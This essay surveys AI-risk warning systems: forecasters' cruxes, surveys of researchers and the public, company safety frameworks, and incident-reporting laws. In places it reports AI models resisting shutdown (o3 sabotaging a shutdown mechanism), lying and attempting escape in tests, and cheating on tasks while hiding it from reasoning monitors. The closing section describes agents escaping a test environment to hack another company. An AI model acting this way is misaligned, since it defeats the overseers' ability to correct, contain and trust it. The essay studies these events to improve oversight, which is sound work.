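Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning about superintelligence can come. An AI system that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, any more than an ape a tenth of the way to being human gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and developers can cite the disaster as a reason to build a better one. For instance, if a terrorist tricks a model into helping, a company can say that a more intelligent model would have recognized the trick.

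They also think people get used to warning signs. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. When models did both in laboratory tests, most people were unconcerned, partly because the tests were contrived and the attempts rare. The essayist Gwern calls the idea of a warning shot circular in practice, because people promise to worry about a risk once an event has convinced them of it. They never have to say which event that would be, so they can dismiss each new one as unconvincing. One defence is to name the event beforehand, which is part of the purpose of capability thresholds.

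Yudkowsky and Soares do see how a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials had wanted to overthrow for years. Officials who already wanted a ban could use an AI disaster in the same way. The example fits Kingdon's model well, but it should also worry people who favour a ban. The officials who are best prepared when a policy window opens may want something else, and a shock makes it harder to check whether their solution suits the problem.

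Others who worry about AI think governments could act without a disaster. They argue that the usual comparisons are misleading because politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before responding. A reactor accident or a chemical spill was unlikely to kill the president, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the people in power. They think leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. They see inattention as the main obstacle, and think campaigners can overcome it by making public statements or pointing to less harmful incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face.

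COVID-19 is some evidence against the idea that leaders will act on a danger that threatens them personally. It put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital while each was leading his country, yet neither country later prepared for the next pandemic as if its leader's life were at risk. But the disease was unlikely to kill any particular leader, and both men recovered. Human extinction would kill every leader, so one who really believed in the risk would have a much stronger reason to act.

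Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, which is why these weapons are supposed to be the best precedent for acting without a disaster. But governments responded to the danger by building the bomb, because they feared that Germany would build it first. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament in 1946, after Hiroshima had shown them what the weapon could do, but they couldn't agree on how to check each other or on who should give up what first. Their leaders understood the threat to their own lives during the arms race that followed, yet they didn't agree to their first limits on testing until August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them to the edge of nuclear war.

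## Surveys and forecasts of what would change people's minds

Gwern complained that people never say which event would make them worry about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, paid 22 people to name such events and estimate how much each would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers.

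### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The sceptics came from an earlier forecasting tournament, where they had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and two were experts in a relevant field. The organisers chose AI safety researchers and other AI specialists for the concerned group, expecting them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To choose this group, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

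The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, the pair summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median in the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited the new attention to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

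### Measuring an alarm before it sounds

The crux that did most to bring the two sides together concerned METR, then called ARC Evals. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude, by the end of 2030, that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. They also estimated the chance of catastrophe if that happened. The researchers could then calculate the chance if it didn't, because the forecasts have to fit together. If C is the alarm and U is the catastrophe,

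P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of the alarm at 35%, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if the alarm sounded. To be consistent, she has to lower it to 15.7% if the alarm doesn't sound. The rise from 20% to 28% measures how much the alarm would move her, perhaps years before it sounds. The same arithmetic limits how far a likely alarm can raise an estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an alarm that would raise their estimate to 1%, because their estimate should then already be above 0.1%.

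These are the median answers for four of the cruxes:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| AI kills large numbers of people twice, more the second time | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |
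| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |

The evaluators' finding would be a strong warning to the sceptics, since it would raise their estimate tenfold, though only to 1%. Even two deadly AI disasters would raise it only to 1.3%. An estimate that low may still be enough to act on. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, so people with very different estimates can still agree on what to do.

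The concerned group's median would stay at 25% after the evaluators' finding. Some members thought the finding would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the danger by 2030. After two deadly disasters the median would fall to 17%, perhaps because members expected governments to respond. Yet when the same group spent ten minutes on a similar question instead of about an hour, its median rose to 37%. The exact figures are not very reliable, because each group had only 11 people and the answers varied so much.

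The researchers expected the METR question to narrow the gap mainly because the concerned group would become a little less worried if 2030 passed without such a finding. They calculated the expected narrowing for a typical pair at about 5%. If there is such a finding, that pair's gap would widen from 23 to 30 percentage points, because the concerned member would move much more than the sceptic.

The forecasts also give a rough idea of how often this alarm would come before a catastrophe. For the median sceptic, the chance of both the finding and a catastrophe is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, out of a total risk of about 0.11%. Evaluators would therefore have raised the alarm by 2030 in about 9% of the futures in which AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. The same calculation for the concerned group gives about 27%. These figures are approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly,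 and an alarm after 2030 might still be early enough.

Among the cruxes for 2030, each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. If the five safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group's estimate would drop sharply and the sceptics' wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than because they want to conform. Still, a group whose members all wait for one another can fail to react as evidence builds up, like the students in the smoke-filled room.

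### What has happened since 2023

The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 is relevant, but a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. In 2023 one sceptic pointed out that models might pass such a test "only barely", and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Someone who imagined a weak pass might change their mind more than they forecast if the real one were frightening, or might find reasons to call it weak.

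The five safety researchers are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Soares has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Unless Soares or Christiano changes his mind, the other three would all have to halve their estimates. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. By its own forecast, the concerned group should now be moving from 25% towards 32%.

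Forecasters on both sides underestimated AI's progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. But these errors need not have made the sceptics more worried. The median member of each group said their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would not change if AI wrote published review articles and top-ten apps by itself.

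### Researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its first survey shows how weak their forecasts can be. AI Impacts asked some of the 352 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported combined estimates of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yudkowsky, who put the figures at 44 and 121, used the contrast against confident forecasters. The inconsistency remained in the October 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

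The dates can also change quickly. The estimate for tasks moved only from 2061 to 2059 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). A year later, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047, although AI Impacts had also invited a wider group of researchers. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys. So researchers came to expect powerful AI more than a decade sooner without thinking it any more dangerous, which is discouraging for anyone who expects impressive new abilities to serve as an alarm.

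The latest wave, from 2024, surveyed 1,580 researchers, and its title describes their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). In the larger 2023 wave, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On one version of the question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Those answers are three years old and predate the incidents of 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That policy preference doesn't show that their risk estimates have risen.

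Some researchers distrust the AI Impacts questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 responded. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from safety enthusiasts answering in large numbers. But it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because someone who has never considered the question may write 5% to mean "small".

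Who answers a survey can affect the results even more than how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50% before the talks began. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event.

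Grace calls the researchers' forecasts rough estimates. She thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried. A survey can disprove that even if every forecast date in it is wrong. Researchers who privately worry can learn that many of their colleagues do too, which directly counters pluralistic ignorance.

### What the public says

Wording matters just as much in polls of the public. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults in October 2025, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But when The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Questions about concern get higher figures,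 since people can worry about something they think unlikely. In September 2026, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Many people also haven't worked out what they think. In the October 2025 poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, a result Android Central (2025) highlighted. At least 24% must therefore have thought both were likely. The general direction of opinion is clearer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

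Surveys that repeat the same question give the best evidence of changing opinion. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. This concern rose during 2025, according to YouGov (2025). In a poll on 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported growing concern. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

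These polls are a poor measure of how the agents' escapes affected opinion between July and November. Their questions differ, and several polls came in September and early October, just after prominent researchers had warned of extinction. Concern that rises in a week of bad news may fade again, as it did after the 2023 pause letter.

### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, taken five months before the congressional elections, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but a quarter of all voters thought so and still left AI off their list. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and listed AI, or roughly 7% of those who thought it likely, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. People who expected AI to end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than others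 to treat it as a political priority.

This may be less irrational than it looks. Some people may expect extinction to be centuries away, as many of the sceptical forecasters expected AI's displacement of humans to be. Others may see nobody worth voting for. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast but that few trusted either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

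Moderate measures have broad support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politicians can safely support such standards, but if few voters will punish them for dropping the standards, a determined industry lobby may influence them more than the 86% do.

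Answering a pollster also commits people to nothing. SmarterArticles describes people who read a researcher's warning of extinction and, within the hour, ask a chatbot to draft an email. This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because one person giving up chatbots would barely reduce the risk. But it does show that stated fear is a poor guide to behaviour, and a forecaster's promise to raise an estimate from 0.1% to 1% is an even poorer guide to what that person would do.

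The people in these surveys usually don't decide whether to pause, either. That depends on a small number of executives and officials, who might face lawsuits, angry investors or a rival government if they ordered a pause. It would be more useful to ask them, publicly and in advance, which finding would make them stop and for how long.

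## Warning systems built by AI companies and governments

AI companies have partly specified in advance what finding would make them stop. Their frontier safety frameworks have five parts. A company names a danger, sets a capability threshold for it, and runs evaluations on new models. Somebody then judges whether the results mean that a model has crossed the threshold. If they judge that it has, the company carries out its planned response, which can range from adding a filter to a halt.

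A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A company can test for this by asking one group of volunteers to plan such a weapon with the model's help and another to plan it with only the internet, then having experts score the plans. The threshold has no numerical cutoff, so somebody still has to decide how large a difference in scores counts as "significantly", and much of the argument about these warning systems is about that decision.

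In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed that developers test both what a model could do in the wrong hands and whether it was inclined to cause harm by itself, and use the results to decide whether to train and release it. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Eleven companies have now followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the same idea.

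### What the companies promise

In its original policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. It now has a short list of things it will do whatever its rivals do, and a longer list of safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to adopting alone. The longer list includes security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing Anthropic's models.

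Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

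Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but decided that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They still see a loss, because a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and a report that calls the risk too high while defending the release will not have the same effect.

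Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a narrower promise, which covers models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until it does at least as well. Neither rule applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous case. In other circumstances, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. In the earlier game between two developers, Anthropic would be a player who pauses after seeing good evidence that the other is being careful. Two such players could keep developing indefinitely while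 each waits for evidence about the other.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each danger has two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even while developing it.

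Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* adds an alert meant to go off before a model reaches one of these levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, though Google judged that it had not reached the level. That September the company extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) notes in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

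OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also allowed themselves exceptions to their safety commitments. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it has to announce the change. Google DeepMind has written that its use of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025

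In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it couldn't rule out the need for stronger ones. Until October 2024, its policy had been to wait until a model reached a set score on a fixed test. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from that month instead required Anthropic to show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold if it wanted to keep its ordinary safeguards.

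Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't rule it out. In one trial, people who had the model's help wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. The decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy.

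Anthropic released the model on 22 May with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Filters check conversations for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and more than 100 security controls make the model harder to steal. The alarm didn't delay the release, because Anthropic had been building these protections since at least the previous October.

This is the best case so far for alarms of this kind. It worked because, as the earlier arithmetic on false alarms showed, doubt is a good enough reason to respond when the response is a small burden and the possible harm is enormous. Most users never ask about nerve agents, so the filters were a much smaller burden on Anthropic than a pause would have been.

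Even here, Anthropic relaxed the standard on 14 May, eight days before the release that required it. Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state. Earlier the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but outsiders would have more confidence in it if someone other than Anthropic had made the decision.

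### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

As written, OpenAI's rule is stricter. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

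OpenAI had to apply this level in August 2026, the month after its agents hacked other companies. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI writes the specification. If it has one ready when a model reaches the level, it may never have to stop. That is sensible if the safeguards are good, since the rule is meant to make development safe, but the rule achieves little if the company writes the specification in a hurry to end an expensive halt. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to see the specification and evidence that the safeguards work.

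### Anthropic's research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has a threshold for AI-driven research because, if AI greatly speeds up AI research, every other danger could arrive before anyone is prepared for it. Anthropic would reach the threshold if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of progress doubled and automation plausibly accounted for much of the increase.

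Meeting the standard of a doubled pace can require algorithms to improve three times as fast as normal. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of progress.

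Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly. Until February 2026 its policy had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the rewritten policy no longer contained that threshold. In July Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the current threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

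Each revision makes some sense on its own, but Anthropic had responded to doubt differently in biology, where it was enough to trigger the warning. In research, doubt led the company to write reports on the risk of sabotage and then to remove the threshold it could barely rule out having crossed.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than the threshold factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Available measurements cannot distinguish that from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

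Anthropic became more candid in its securities filings over about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document dated the day before had concluded that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold.

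The two statements are compatible. Acting on a forecast is the right approach for a warning system when much of the evidence, according to the filing, comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmarks show a faster pace, the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

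The changes were mostly to the company's plans for monitoring itself. At this threshold, Anthropic aims to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It doesn't have to pause. OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no rival was close. According to Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site DoNews, the company had written in the 2 November filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a rule to preserve human control.

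The announcement was badly placed to serve as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because it was a sentence in a long document for investors. People could learn of it individually, but they wouldn't know that everyone else had read it too. Zinner looked for a separate statement in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none.

### Reporting incidents to governments

Governments have mostly built warning systems that respond to incidents rather than to what an AI model can do. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must report "serious incidents", and a code of practice sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026,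 allows 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores its own thresholds may therefore be breaking California law, although it can still change the thresholds.

Most of the triggers in the reporting rules require harm to have happened already, which is a serious flaw. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identified it by comparing the rules with older systems and working through ten cases. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer would know about the theft at once but might never learn what the thief did with the model. All four kinds of serious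 incident in the EU's law also require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

Gomez and colleagues found one trigger in SB 53 that does not require confirmed harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls. This is probably the most useful trigger in either law for detecting a loss of control, because it can apply while the developer can still respond.

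Governments must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, without waiting to see how many people catch it. Gomez and colleagues propose treating the theft of model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over a model the same way. Such a rule would produce false alarms, but an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missed smallpox outbreak.

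Harm that comes in small pieces can also fall outside the rules. SB 53's main test for a catastrophe is whether a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Ten cyberattacks that each did $200 million in damage would total $2 billion, but none would pass the $1 billion threshold. European banks already have to add up computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues want AI companies to do the same.

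Some harms can't be counted as separate incidents. By OpenAI's own figures, about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by any such harm would go off constantly. Banks expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could similarly watch for a sudden change in the rate of these harms.

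Even specialists find it hard to write rules that catch near misses. In the trial, Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria they had designed themselves. The criteria produced only a lower-level alert for an autonomous agent that had pursued its own strategy against people's wishes, and they excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

### Warning levels and emergency plans

IST has proposed a scale, with five warning levels above a baseline, for officials who have to judge how worrying the evidence is as a whole. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that an attack may be coming and then look for them. The signs on IST's scale include AI systems that deceive people, resist shutdown, acquire resources without permission or secretly pursue goals of their own.

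| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1: Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same sign |
| 3: High | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, concealment, or measurable harm |
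| 5: Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is happening on a large scale |

The most important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. One of the scale's designers explained in IST's *Q&A* that people can still intervene and change course at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

The scale's ratings depend heavily on where an incident happens. In 79 of 100 runs of a test by the nonprofit Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. By itself, that result is only a Level 1 sign because it came from a controlled experiment. Level 4 is ambiguous because its conditions, which range from widespread incidents to three signs in a single case, are joined by "and/or". One official could rate a break-in at a single company as Level 2 while another rates it as Level 4.

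IST takes no position on the current level. It warns that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used. The scale doesn't specify who declares a level or what anyone must then do. An official could use it to explain a worry to a minister, as Britain does with its terrorism threat levels, but it won't make a reluctant minister act.

China's systems for responding to AI emergencies are more developed than its systems for detecting dangerous abilities. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparation, monitoring for early signs, rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten kinds and four levels of severity.

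These guidelines are not binding, and Chinese rules so far deal mainly with forbidden content and ordinary security failures. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, comes closer to the Western policies. It has "yellow lines", which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory. They compare the frameworks to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

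Countries also need emergency plans for AI. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes loss-of-control risks as "increasingly plausible" and still unaddressed. British planners rank dangers by how likely and how harmful they are, but their assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. An influenza pandemic topped the country's list from 2008 to 2020, but the planners preparing for one didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

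Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest planning for AI crises by starting with what a government would need to be able to do. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. They don't first have to agree on how likely this is.

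In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government abilities against a range of crises. Some loss-of-control crises needed 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 95% chance of having each ability in working order, independent of the others, it would have all 12 only about 54% of the time. At most two people rated each ability, so the figure of 12 is illustrative and too weak a basis for planning. The abilities to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries are a sturdier result, because they ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. A government can work on both before it has decided how worried to be.

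### How built alarms fail

The same model could trigger a warning at one company and not at another. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic has never had a formal one and removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind looks for progress substantially faster than in the past. A threefold speedup at all three companies would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one, and whether it met Google's would depend on what "substantially" means. Some events fall outside every policy. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, which leaves nobody sure how dangerous it is.

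Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, as Williams and Freund note. Outside review helps, but it depends on what the company shares. For its *Updated Review* of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring. METR could disagree in public, and later did, but it could not change Anthropic's decision.

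A company that judges its own warning signs faces a dilemma about how strong the response should be. If an alarm triggers an expensive halt, the company has a reason to decide that the evidence falls just short. Anthropic gave this as one argument for its 2026 rewrite. If the alarm triggers only reports and better record-keeping, the company can more easily sound it early, as Anthropic did that November, but the alarm does less to reduce the danger. An outside judge could avoid the dilemma because the halt wouldn't cost it money. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety, and whether the case is good enough.

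A warning system can also fail because training has removed the signal it relies on. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If a model plans to cheat on a task, the plan often appears in its reasoning. Penalising such reasoning during training can stop the cheating, but it can also teach the model to cheat without writing about it.

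In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone counting only those, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect from a deliberate experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). To catch shortcuts that a model doesn't mention, developers have to compare what it writes with what it does, which is easier for a short coding task than for a plan that unfolds over weeks. Google cited the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise written reasoning. That rule is hard to keep because a model that admits to cheating looks worse to customers and regulators than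 one that cheats without saying so. Monitoring can also have simpler gaps, such as activity that nobody watches or ways for an agent to avoid the monitor.

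## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 and the signs that preceded it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. They were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software, and they were looking for ways to cheat. The first signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier, but they did not prevent the incident, even though OpenAI had monitoring tools, security staff and a written policy on dangerous models.

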